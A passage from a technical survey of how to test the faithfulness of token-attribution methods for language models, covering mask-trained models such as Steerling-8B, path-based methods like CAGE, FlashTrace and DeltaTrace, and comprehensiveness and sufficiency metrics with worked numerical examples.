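The closest precedent is from 2021, when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on text with randomly dropped words so that they could find what they called greedy rationales. A rationale is a small set of earlier words from which the model still makes the same prediction. The greedy method starts with almost no context and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the predicted token, until that token is the most probable. Most of the contexts it tries have gaps, so the model has to be able to predict from incomplete text.

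This shows that one can train a decoder on incomplete contexts and then explain that same decoder. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that Vafa and colleagues did not check whether the partial contexts had become familiar to the model. A rationale is also narrower in scope than an attribution. It is a set of words that is enough for a prediction, and other words may have been enough as well.

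Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest three other approaches, none of which they tested. One is the training described above, with random mask symbols in the input and the next-token objective unchanged. They compare the mask symbol to the unknown-word symbol of older language models and note that a developer could add this training to an existing model as an extra stage. Only this approach would produce a faithfulness measurable model that still generates text from left to right.

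The second route is to convert the decoder into a masked language model that reads in both directions, which they describe as fairly straightforward. This suits classification, where the converted model can replace the original. It doesn't help explain text that the original decoder generated, because the converted model is a substitute, as in ROAR, and processes the same prompt differently.

The third approach requires no training. The tester replaces words with "[REDACTED]" and tells an instruction-tuned model that the text may contain redacted information. This works even for models that are available only through a paid service. Such models were plausibly trained on redacted documents and learned roughly what the marker means. But that being plausible isn't enough to satisfy the validity condition, and training on documents with scattered redactions is poor preparation for a prompt that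 is 80% redacted. The marker may also take up several tokens, which can shift the positions of later words.

A tester who uses this prompt should include the same instruction with the unredacted text, so that the instruction doesn't contribute to the measured difference. The tester can also run the check with everything hidden. If the model classifies fully redacted reviews less accurately than always guessing the most frequent class would, the marker is affecting the model's predictions as well as hiding words.

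For tasks with long outputs, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar say that one can simply replace accuracy with a measure of text overlap such as ROUGE or BLEU. This gives the tester a score to plot, but the tester still has to choose between a fixed and a regenerated continuation, and these measures penalize correct answers that are worded differently.

### Steerling-8B: a language model trained with masks from the start

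Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the idea to pretraining. Their Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion language model, meaning it learns to fill in missing tokens. All the results below are the company's own.

During training, each token in a passage is replaced by a mask symbol with probability t, and t varies from passage to passage. With M for the set of masked positions, the loss is

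L = average over i in M of −log p(xᵢ | masked text)

Unlike the decoder training above, this objective trains the model to predict the hidden tokens themselves. The mask symbol therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", which is the baseline an attribution needs.

Steerling-8B divides text into blocks of 64 tokens. A token can attend to everything in its own block, including later tokens, and to all earlier blocks, but not to later blocks. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and predicts all 64 tokens at once. It keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, runs again with that token filled in, and repeats until the block is complete, then starts the next block. The model can store its computations for finished blocks and reuse them, as an ordinary decoder does.

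By a strict definition, this is not a decoder-only model. Changing a token can alter the states of up to 63 tokens before it as well as those after it, and the model doesn't write one token at a time from left to right within a block. It shows that mask training is possible for a model that generates long texts, but not that the same training would work for an ordinary decoder.

Two details of the training matter for testing attributions. First, each block gets its own masking rate, so the model trains on heavily masked blocks next to nearly complete ones. Second, when the company fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, it masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answer, although the model only had to predict the answer. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose recipe the company followed, masks only the answer at this stage. Attribution tests use prompts with missing tokens,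 and without this change the fine-tuning would have included none.

#### What the masking cost

The company trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens over about 21 days, using 320 A100 processors, and then on another 150 billion tokens. The first stage gives some evidence of how mask training can harm a model. During that stage, the company gradually raised the typical masking rate from 20% to 80%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run, at a rate of about 50%, and had fallen by about a quarter by the end.

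To check the cause, the team continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with two different schedules. With uniformly drawn masking rates, the MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6%. With rates centred on 80%, it fell to 28.0%. The heavier masking did slightly better on school arithmetic, at 35.5% against 32.8%, so the damage did not extend to every task. It had also done slightly better in small trial runs beforehand, which suggests that a developer can't rely on small models to find a safe amount of masking.

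The next table gives average benchmark scores for the finished model and for open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
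| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because every peer used 2 to 16 times as much compute for training. The base version scores about 11% below its peers' average. The instruction-tuned version scores about 26% below, so "competitive" describes it less well. Most of the peers' scores come from their own reports or other outside sources, so testing procedures may differ. The peers are also small models from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much mask training would lower a current frontier model's scores.

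Steerling-8B's lower scores may have a cause other than masking, since LLaDA is also a masked diffusion model and did about as well as LLaMA3. Steerling-8B had less training, and it passes its predictions through a concept module, a layer that breaks each prediction into contributions from topics people can recognize.

The company's main claim about capability is that interpretability reduces it by only a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The evidence compares models with and without the concept module, not mask training with next-token training. The experiments included models trained both ways, but the reported loss is exact for one kind and an upper bound for the other, and the company compares only models of the same kind. The capability lost by using mask training instead of next-token training therefore remains unmeasured.

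#### How it attributes an output to the prompt

Steerling-8B can explain a passage of its output, called a chunk, which is typically about 150 tokens of ordinary text. For each prompt token, the company computes integrated gradients, using the mask symbol as the baseline. If Tᵢ is the embedding of prompt token i and T_mask that of the mask symbol, the score for an output token y is

φᵢ = (1/S) Σₛ (Tᵢ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y(T⁽ˢ⁾), where T⁽ˢ⁾ = T_mask + (s/S)(Tᵢ − T_mask)

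The path from the mask to the real token has S steps. At each step, the method measures how strongly the logit ℓ_y responds to a small movement along the path, then averages the results. The formula covers one output token. Adding up the scores for all the output tokens in a chunk would give each prompt token one score for the whole chunk, and the company adds up contributions this way when it attributes a chunk to concepts.

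Training covers only the two ends of the integrated gradients path, although Madsen and colleagues say that the path runs through states the model was trained on. The points in between are blends, such as half "France" and half mask. A trained mask makes a full replacement valid, but integrated gradients also depends on how the model responds to these blends.

The meaning of the scores depends on which tokens move along the path, which the formula doesn't specify. If only token i moves and the rest of the prompt stays fixed, then with enough steps the score equals ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x∖i). This is the leave-one-out score from the company's own definition of input attribution, and one could compute it exactly by masking the token and running the model once more.

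The usual form of integrated gradients moves all the tokens together. This takes less compute for long prompts, because 50 steps cover every token at once, while leave-one-out needs 1,000 extra runs for 1,000 tokens. But the scores no longer have to match the effect of masking one token. In the "not good" example, if the model applies the same rule to blends as to whole words, integrated gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values, including the misleading +0.5 for "good". These scores fail the agreement condition for single removals even though the mask is valid.

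None of the company's four main measures of interpretability tests these input scores. All four concern the concept module: whether the model detects the right concepts, whether known concepts overlap with those it discovered on its own, how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, and whether each concept points to related words. The case for the input attribution rests on how the model was trained, which is good support for validity but doesn't show agreement.

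Because the company has released the model, others can run the missing test. They could mask the top 10% of prompt tokens by score, then the next 10%, and compare the resulting curve with the one from random masking, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did with RoBERTa. Integrated gradients did worse than plain leave-one-out on SST-2 and no better on bAbI-2, so including leave-one-out would show whether integrated gradients is worth using on a model that can handle masks.

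### A trained mask still changes how later tokens are read

Mask training lets a tester rule out the possibility that the output dropped only because the input was strange. The drop still combines the hidden word's direct effect with its effect through other words. For example, hiding "river" also changes how the model processes "bank".

The trained mask does make the interaction between two words measurable. For tokens i and j, it is

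ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x∖i) − ℓ_y(x∖j) + ℓ_y(x∖ij)

where x∖ij has both tokens masked. With the earlier scores of −2 for "not good", +2 for "good", −1 for "not" and 0 for an empty text, this gives −2 − 2 + 1 + 0 = −3, the amount that no list of single scores could represent. On an ordinary decoder, part of this number could come from the model's reaction to unfamiliar gaps, and that part may well grow when two words are missing instead of one. On a model trained with masks, all four runs use familiar kinds of input. The number of pairs still makes this expensive for long prompts.

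The model can still guess the hidden word even with a better mask. Training improves its guesses, so predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons" may get scores even closer to zero.

With a fixed continuation, a word hidden in the prompt may still appear in the output, as "John" does in the remark about the job applicant. A model trained with masks in every part of the text would accept a mask there too. But the rest of the remark may be favourable only because the name was in the prompt when the model generated the remark, and masking the name in both places does not remove that influence.

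## Trace influence that passes through other tokens

In the screening example, the applicant's name affected the interview recommendation mostly through the remark the model wrote first. The most common way to explain generated text misses this influence because it scores each generated token directly against the prompt, discards any scores for earlier generated tokens, and adds up the rest. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

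Whether row attribution loses anything depends on the output. Suppose each score is the drop in one generated token's log-probability when the tester removes prompt token i. If the continuation is held fixed, these drops add up to the drop in the whole continuation's log-probability, so row attribution gives the right score for it.

But if the tester explains only the recommendation, changing John to Mary has a direct score of 0.134. If the model also writes a new remark after the change, the log-probability of an interview falls by log(0.75 / 0.22) = 1.23, about nine times as much.

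Regenerating the text measures this larger effect, but it takes many runs for every prompt token. The methods below estimate the missing influence from the text the model has already generated.

### Split a prediction without rerunning the model

Some indirect influence passes through hidden states within a single run of the model. To follow it, Oh and Schuler replace the one state that a decoder keeps at each position with several vectors, one for each input token the position can read. A further vector, the remainder, collects learned constants that belong to no token. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token's vector. Each layer then updates the vectors in three steps:

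1. Normalization rescales every vector by the spread of the full state, not by the vector's own spread.
2. Attention combines the vectors from different positions, using the attention weights from the original run.
3. The small network that follows attention contains a curved function. The decomposition replaces the curve with its tangent line at the value the full state had. It applies the line's slope to each token's vector and adds the intercept to the remainder.

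Every step is now linear, so the vectors still add up to the original state. At the end, the logits z are the sum of a contribution zₖ from each token k and a remainder. To remove token k, Oh and Schuler subtract its contribution:

p(next token without k) = softmax(z − zₖ)

The score is the resulting drop in log-probability. One run gives these scores for every prediction in the text, though it is slower than an ordinary run because it can't use the usual optimized matrix multiplication.

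The subtraction keeps the attention weights, the normalization and the slopes from the original run, but changing the token would alter all three. The earlier attention example showed how much fixed weights can leave out, and fixed slopes cause a similar error. Suppose a unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It receives +3 from one token and −2 from another, so it outputs 1, with a slope of 1. The decomposition splits this output into +3 and −2. Subtracting the first token's part leaves −2, but the unit would output 0 if it received only the −2.

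Oh and Schuler's three experiments used the scores to study which words OPT models, a family of decoders, rely on. None of them compared the scores with the effect of removing a token. The strongest predictor of a high score was how often two words occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do, followed by grammatical links and then links between mentions of the same person or thing. For personal pronouns, the highest-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention only 27% of the time, while choosing the most recent word of the same type was right 37% of the time. Oh and Schuler infer that the models don't rely mainly on earlier mentions to predict pronouns, but this holds only if the scores are faithful.

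The decomposition also treats every generated token as a new source. When the model predicts the full stop after "The capital of France is Paris", the decomposition can trace part of that prediction back to "France" through the state at "Paris". But it credits the contribution from the embedding of "Paris" entirely to "Paris", so the scores for the full stop don't reflect that the model wrote "Paris" because of "France".

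### CAGE adds up every path

Walker and Ewetz address this with Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), which works on top of any attribution method for single predictions, called the base method:

1. Score each generated token against all earlier tokens, both prompt and generated.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each token's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Store them as a row of a square table A, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens.
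4. Compute Y = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Take the output token's row of Y and read off the prompt columns. For an output of several tokens, add their rows.

The formula in step 4 is short for A + A² + A³ and so on. A contains direct influence, A² sums the influence along all paths with one token in between, and A³ does the same for paths with two. The series ends because influence only runs forward in the text.

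Take a prompt of two tokens, p1 and p2, and three generated tokens, g1, g2 and g3. Suppose steps 1 to 3 give these rows:

| Generated token | p1 | p2 | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| g3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Direct scores for g3 give all the credit within the prompt to p2. To include the paths, work down the table. The total influence on g1 is 0.9 from p1 and 0.1 from p2. For g2, it is

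- p1: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73
- p2: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

and for g3,

- p1: 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.674
- p2: 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.326

p1, which has no direct influence on g3, now has twice the score of the other token. The single path from p1 through g1 and g2 contributes 0.504, three quarters of p1's score.

Anyone who implements CAGE should use the matrix formula, because the paper's formula for one row, taken literally, counts only paths with at most one token in between. In this example it would give 0.17 and 0.27, which don't add up to 1.

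### How much the graph improved the scores

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). To save computation, they scored whole sentences instead of tokens. Their five base methods were integrated gradients, ReAGent, perturbation, context length probing (CLP) and attention × integrated gradients. Perturbation here means leave-one-out for whole sentences. CLP replaces sentences in the same way but measures the change in the whole distribution of next tokens. Attention × integrated gradients multiplies the integrated gradients scores by attention weights.

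The three datasets required models to list facts from a prompt, solve arithmetic word problems, and answer questions that combine several facts.

The paper's abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, but that figure and the maximum gain of 134% come from a different measure, attribution coverage. To measure coverage, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and calculated the fraction of original sentences whose score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method. In the other three, all of which involved gradients, coverage fell slightly, for instance from 0.160 to 0.151.

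The increase in coverage averaged 40% but varied widely between base methods. Averaged over the four models, it was 90% for perturbation, 84% for ReAGent, 15% for CLP, 7% for attention × integrated gradients and 4% for integrated gradients.

Coverage measures plausibility more than faithfulness because it assumes the model relied about equally on every sentence a person would consider relevant. If the model solved a problem mainly from one sentence, a faithful attribution would score badly.

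The faithfulness tests erased sentences by replacing them with end-of-text tokens, then measured the probability of the original output. RISE is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. MAS also checks whether the probability falls in proportion to the scores. CAGE did better than row attribution in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%, though some gains were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The table gives both kinds of result for Qwen 3 8B on the arithmetic problems.

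| Base method | Coverage: row | Coverage: CAGE | RISE: row | RISE: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| CLP | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

The best base method depends on which of the two measures is used. Integrated gradients has the highest coverage but one of the worst RISE scores. The RISE scores are also flawed because perturbation and CLP use the same unfamiliar end-of-text replacements as the test.

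### What the graph assumes

Multiplying along a path assumes that influence spreads in fixed proportions. Suppose a model writes "Anna has 12 apples", relying equally on a prompt sentence that introduces Anna and one that gives the number. It then writes "12 / 3 = 4", which needs only the number. Multiplying still assigns the sentence about Anna half of the influence that passes through "Anna has 12 apples". Scoring tokens separately would help here, because "Anna" and "12" would have their own rows instead of being mixed in one sentence score.

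This affects one of the paper's own examples, in which a model listed facts 2, 3 and 5 from a prompt. Walker and Ewetz used CAGE to explain the last two, and it also gave some credit to fact 2. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. That may be true, but the formula passes credit to fact 2 whenever the first generated sentence influences the later ones, for any reason.

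The second assumption is that no influence is negative. If two prompt tokens have raw scores of +4 and −3, CAGE turns them into 1 and 0, so the second token's negative influence is lost. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores make the sums unstable. Dividing +4 and −3 by their sum, which is 1, leaves 4 and −3, and those numbers can grow with every further step. Walker and Ewetz also point out that older attribution methods suppress negative signals for similar reasons.

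They tested both choices on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B. With perturbation as the base method, RISE (lower is better) was 0.186 for full CAGE, 0.212 without the division, 0.214 when they also kept negative scores, and 0.241 for row attribution. They conclude that relaxing either choice consistently makes the scores worse. But with attention × integrated gradients, leaving out the division improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. On the larger Qwen 3 14B, perturbation without the division did slightly worse than row attribution.

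Making every row add up to 1 also discards the size of an effect. If removing either of two prompt tokens lowers a generated token's log-probability by 0.01, the generated token's row is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if removing either one lowered it by 5. A full stop that the model would have written after almost any prompt therefore passes on as much influence as a decisive number.

Errors in the base method carry over too. If g2's weight on g1 in the worked example were 0.5 instead of 0.7, with the difference going to p2, p1's final score would fall from 0.674 to 0.53. Perturbation adds another error. Masking a prompt sentence changes the hidden states at generated sentences that stay in place, so the direct score already includes influence through those states, and the graph counts some of it again as a path.

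Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's computation. This answers the objection that transformers aren't linear, but an abstraction can still predict badly. They also conclude that CAGE better captures the model's causal reasoning, and that stronger claim needs evidence that the path scores predict what happens when the prompt changes.

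### Tracing long reasoning

CAGE scores every pair of generated and earlier sentences, which becomes slow when a model reasons for thousands of tokens. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method, FlashTrace, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They first tested AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backward through the layers, on Qwen3-8B. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total score for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. Row attribution discards the score assigned to the reasoning, so little of the total remains for ranking the prompt tokens.

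FlashTrace explains many generated tokens at once. In attention, what source token j adds to position i is an attention weight αᵢⱼ times a vector vⱼ that doesn't depend on i. The contribution to a whole span is therefore

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The program computes each vector once and adds up the scalar weights. It scores each source by how much removing that source's contribution would reduce the size of the span's summed state, and sets negative scores to zero. Pan and colleagues note that this measures how much information a token contributes, not its causal effect. Summing the states can also hide contributions that cancel across positions.

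The method then repeats the calculation. The first pass explains the answer, and the next pass, or hop, explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first pass. If ρ is the share of the first-pass score that went to the reasoning, the prompt's score after two passes is its score from the first plus ρ times its score from the second. Each further hop adds the prompt's score from that hop, multiplied by the reasoning shares from all earlier passes.

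Pan and colleagues use one hop after the first pass and say that this is usually enough, but it wouldn't be in the worked example. Assuming that scores combine in proportion, as in CAGE, one hop gives p1 0.17 and p2 0.27, and leaves 0.56 on g1. A second hop passes that 0.56 on to p1 and p2, which brings them to their full scores of 0.674 and 0.326 and reverses their ranking.

FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to explain 5,000 generated tokens, while the fastest alternative, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a full token-by-token trace on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. The full trace took 11.2 seconds and had a RISE score of 0.116 (lower is better), while FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and scored 0.128. The paper describes this as matching the full trace, though the score is 10% worse. FlashTrace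 scored clearly better than IFR on MoreHopQA (0.128 against 0.146) but only slightly better on MATH, a set of mathematics problems (0.348 against 0.354).

*Tracing the Evidence* presents VTRACE, which adds up all paths for models that read images as well as text. VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of making each row add up to 1. It also multiplies each path by a factor γ for every step, so longer paths count for less when γ is below 1. In one example, an officer's cap was relevant to the answer, but direct scores ranked it 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path moved it to 51st, and adding up all the paths moved it to 2nd.

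The choice of γ can affect the results as much as the paths do. If every step in the worked example halved the influence, p1's share would fall from 67% to 51%, because most of its influence passes through three steps. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE reduced the average RISE deletion score by 18.0% when the test ranked image and text tokens together. Part of this gain may come from a separate rescaling of the image and text scores, based on how much masking each kind of input lowers the response's probability.

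In a conversation, a source can also influence the latest answer through the model's earlier answers. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces an answer to earlier turns, then traces those turns to still earlier ones. Across four openly available models, this method found 82–94% of the known sources, compared with 11–38% for a single pass. These figures don't measure how well the method predicts what would happen without those sources.

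*FlowTracer*, another 2026 method, builds a similar graph from attention weights. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* describes it as a way to reward, during reinforcement learning, the tokens that matter most to the answer.

### Comparing two runs

A tester explaining the whole response doesn't need to follow paths between generated tokens, because the direct effects on all of them add up to the total effect on the response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It computes the log-probability of the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-text tokens. It then divides the difference among those tokens, keeping negative scores.

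To do this, DeltaTrace works backward through the model using slopes between the two runs. For example, if a unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and its input is 1 in the original run and −3 in the other, its output changes by 1 while its input changes by 4, so the slope is 0.25. The tangent slope in the original run is 1, which would wrongly predict an output change of 4.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both can change. Suppose a weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.5 to 1.8. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity:

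- change in value: 0.55 × 2 = 1.1
- change in weight: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

The parts add up to 1.3, the full change. Oh and Schuler's method would keep the weight fixed.

DeltaTrace's final scores add up exactly to the effect of masking all the tokens together, but a token's score may not match the effect of masking that token alone. If the −3 interaction in "not good" came from a single product, DeltaTrace would split it equally and give "good" the same misleading +0.5 as Shapley values. The usual doubt about validity also applies to its reference run, which uses a prompt full of end-of-text tokens.

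Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,243 examples from the FlashTrace study. DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks. Some of the results follow.

| Task | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys in a long text | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Find 4 keys | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Find 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
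| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace at lowering the probability of the response on all three tasks that asked for several keys, but it found more of the sentences labelled as containing the answer on each task, for example 67% against 46% with two keys. Doing well on one of these measures evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. The two methods took about the same time on 16 examples, 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 for FlashTrace, and DeltaTrace used slightly less memory.

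The study also casts doubt on one of FlashTrace's best results. In a task that requires following a variable through several assignments, Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace recovered 70% of the relevant tokens, compared with 21% for AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens and counted only tokens in the body of the passage. With the same 10% limit on selected tokens, AttnLRP recovered 83%, FlashTrace 72% and DeltaTrace 94%. Much of the original gap therefore seems to depend on the setup of the comparison. AttnLRP and DeltaTrace also recovered most of the relevant tokens without tracing through generated tokens, so finding the source doesn't always require that step.

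The deletion tests for CAGE, FlashTrace, VTRACE and DeltaTrace all score the original text. This suits DeltaTrace, which explains that text. But because the reasoning stays fixed, these are poor tests of whether path scores capture a prompt token's influence on which reasoning the model writes. A tester could check this by changing one prompt sentence at a time, having the model rewrite its reasoning and answer many times, and seeing whether the sentences with the highest path scores change the answer most often. Even a few dozen prompts would provide evidence that these studies lack.

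## Score the explanation against a fair baseline

Once a tester has chosen an output and a way to remove tokens, two standard scores summarize the erasure test. Let r be the tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability without those tokens, and sufficiency is the drop with only those tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

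sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | only r)

DeYoung and colleagues introduced both scores in 2020, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives them in this form. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

In an invented example, a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", and an attribution identifies "capital" and "France" as the important words. Removing those two words lowers the probability to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80. Keeping only those two words lowers it to 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.30.

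Each score can mislead. Comprehensiveness is low when the remaining text repeats the information in r, even if the model relied on r. Sufficiency looks good for any attribution that keeps most of the text.

Sufficiency is also awkward to test on a decoder. Reducing a prompt to "Capital France" removes the "is" that leads the model to name a city next, and reducing a chat prompt to its top tokens would usually delete the instruction. A tester can avoid this by keeping the instruction in every version and removing only content.

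Both scores depend on how many tokens r contains, so testers usually average over several sizes, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also need a random baseline. If removing the attribution's two words lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.80, and removing two random words lowers it by 0.50 on average, the attribution's advantage is 0.30. The random test has to remove the same number of tokens and replace them in the same way. A stricter baseline would also match the type of word, for example by removing random nouns when the attribution chose nouns.

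### Soft scores

The ordinary (hard) scores treat all removed tokens alike. Two attributions that both select "like" and "movie" get the same result, even if they rank the two tokens in opposite orders. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions that use the size of each token's attribution score.

The soft test zeroes random parts of each token's embedding. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each number in the embedding with a probability equal to the token's score. The probability is one minus the score when measuring comprehensiveness. A token with a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 768 numbers therefore keeps about 614 of them for sufficiency and 154 for comprehensiveness.

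Zhao and Aletras also divide each drop by D, the drop when the whole input is set to zero. If zeroing the whole prompt in the "Paris" example leaves a probability of 0.05, D is 0.85. Normalized comprehensiveness is then 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.30 / 0.85 = 0.65. Higher is better for both normalized scores.

They checked how often each metric rated a real attribution above a random one, using BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of pairs on average, compared with 39.4% for the hard version. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, compared with 34.9%. Ties presumably counted against the real attribution, which may explain some of the figures below 50%, but even the best of the four metrics was barely better than chance. The check also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is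 what an erasure test is supposed to determine.

Zhao and Aletras expect the soft test to produce less unusual input because it doesn't have to remove any token completely. They describe it as a form of dropout, which zeroes random values during training. A model trained with dropout is somewhat prepared for this, but only at the dropout rate its developers used. For ordinary decoders, the soft test has the same validity problem as the test of ReAGent.

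### Larger scores keep more words

In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in the soft scores. Their version of the test randomly keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding, again with a probability set by the token's score. With ten tokens, an attribution with an average score of 0.6 is expected to keep 6 tokens, while one with an average of 0.2 is expected to keep 2. The first will usually get the better sufficiency score because the model receives more of the text, even if the attribution ranks the tokens no better.

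Large scores also help with soft comprehensiveness. In this test, the first attribution leaves only 4 words in place and the second leaves 8, so the first changes the output more. In the extreme case, an attribution that gives every token a score of 1 gets 1 on both tests, because the sufficiency test removes nothing and the comprehensiveness test removes everything. It gets these results even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two test scores together to rank attribution methods for large language models, but this doesn't cancel the advantage of large scores.

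Huang and Chan's correction makes every attribution keep the same expected number of words. It raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m tokens equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose attribution A gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and attribution B gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words the same way, but A keeps 1.8 words on average and B keeps 1.26. B's scores are the squares of A's, so setting α to 2 turns A into B. After the correction, the two get the same result at every target.

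This is fairer, but it undermines the paper's claim that attributions which do well have scores that are well-calibrated probabilities of importance. A and B can't both be calibrated, yet the corrected metric gives them the same score. The formula also can't change a score of exactly 0, so an attribution that gives 0 to seven of ten words can never keep more than three, however small α gets.

### What changed on Llama and Mistral

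The same paper proposes an attribution method, also called Grad-ELLM. To score a token, the method multiplies the vector that attention reads from that token by two weights, sums the products, and sets negative totals to zero. One weight reflects how well the token matches the position making the prediction, and the other is the gradient of the predicted token's logit. The method also replaces the usual softmax weights with a flatter version, which spreads the scores over more tokens.

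Huang and Chan tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three classification datasets and two text generation datasets. Before the correction, the flaw was easy to see on IMDB film reviews with Llama. The expected number of words kept was 80 for random scores, 62 for Grad-ELLM, and 8 to 21 for the other seven methods. Random scores and Grad-ELLM also had the highest soft sufficiency, at 0.132 and 0.138, and no other method was above 0.091.

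After the correction, Grad-ELLM and random scores stayed first and second, but the order of the other methods changed. Raw attention rose from eighth to third of nine, and a method that multiplies gradients by a layer's activations fell from third to joint last. The next table gives some of the corrected results, averaged over the five datasets. Higher values are better.

| Attribution | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
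|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Plain gradients | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

Random scores did better than every method except Grad-ELLM on Llama, and better than all of them on Mistral's comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads importance widely across the text, so random removal disrupts it more. The metric may also be flawed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, Llama's comprehensiveness was 2.462 for Grad-ELLM and 2.381 for random scores. A value above 1 means that zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them. Removing a word like "not" can have that effect, but random removal seems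 unlikely to have it so often unless the partly zeroed text was itself confusing the model.

An ordinary deletion test on the classification datasets ranked the methods very differently. It removed words in steps of 5% and measured how often the label flipped. Random scores came last on Llama and second to last on Mistral, as one would hope. Value Zeroing, which had the lowest corrected sufficiency on both models, came first on Llama and second on Mistral. ReAGent, which did well on soft comprehensiveness in its own paper, was close to random on both models.

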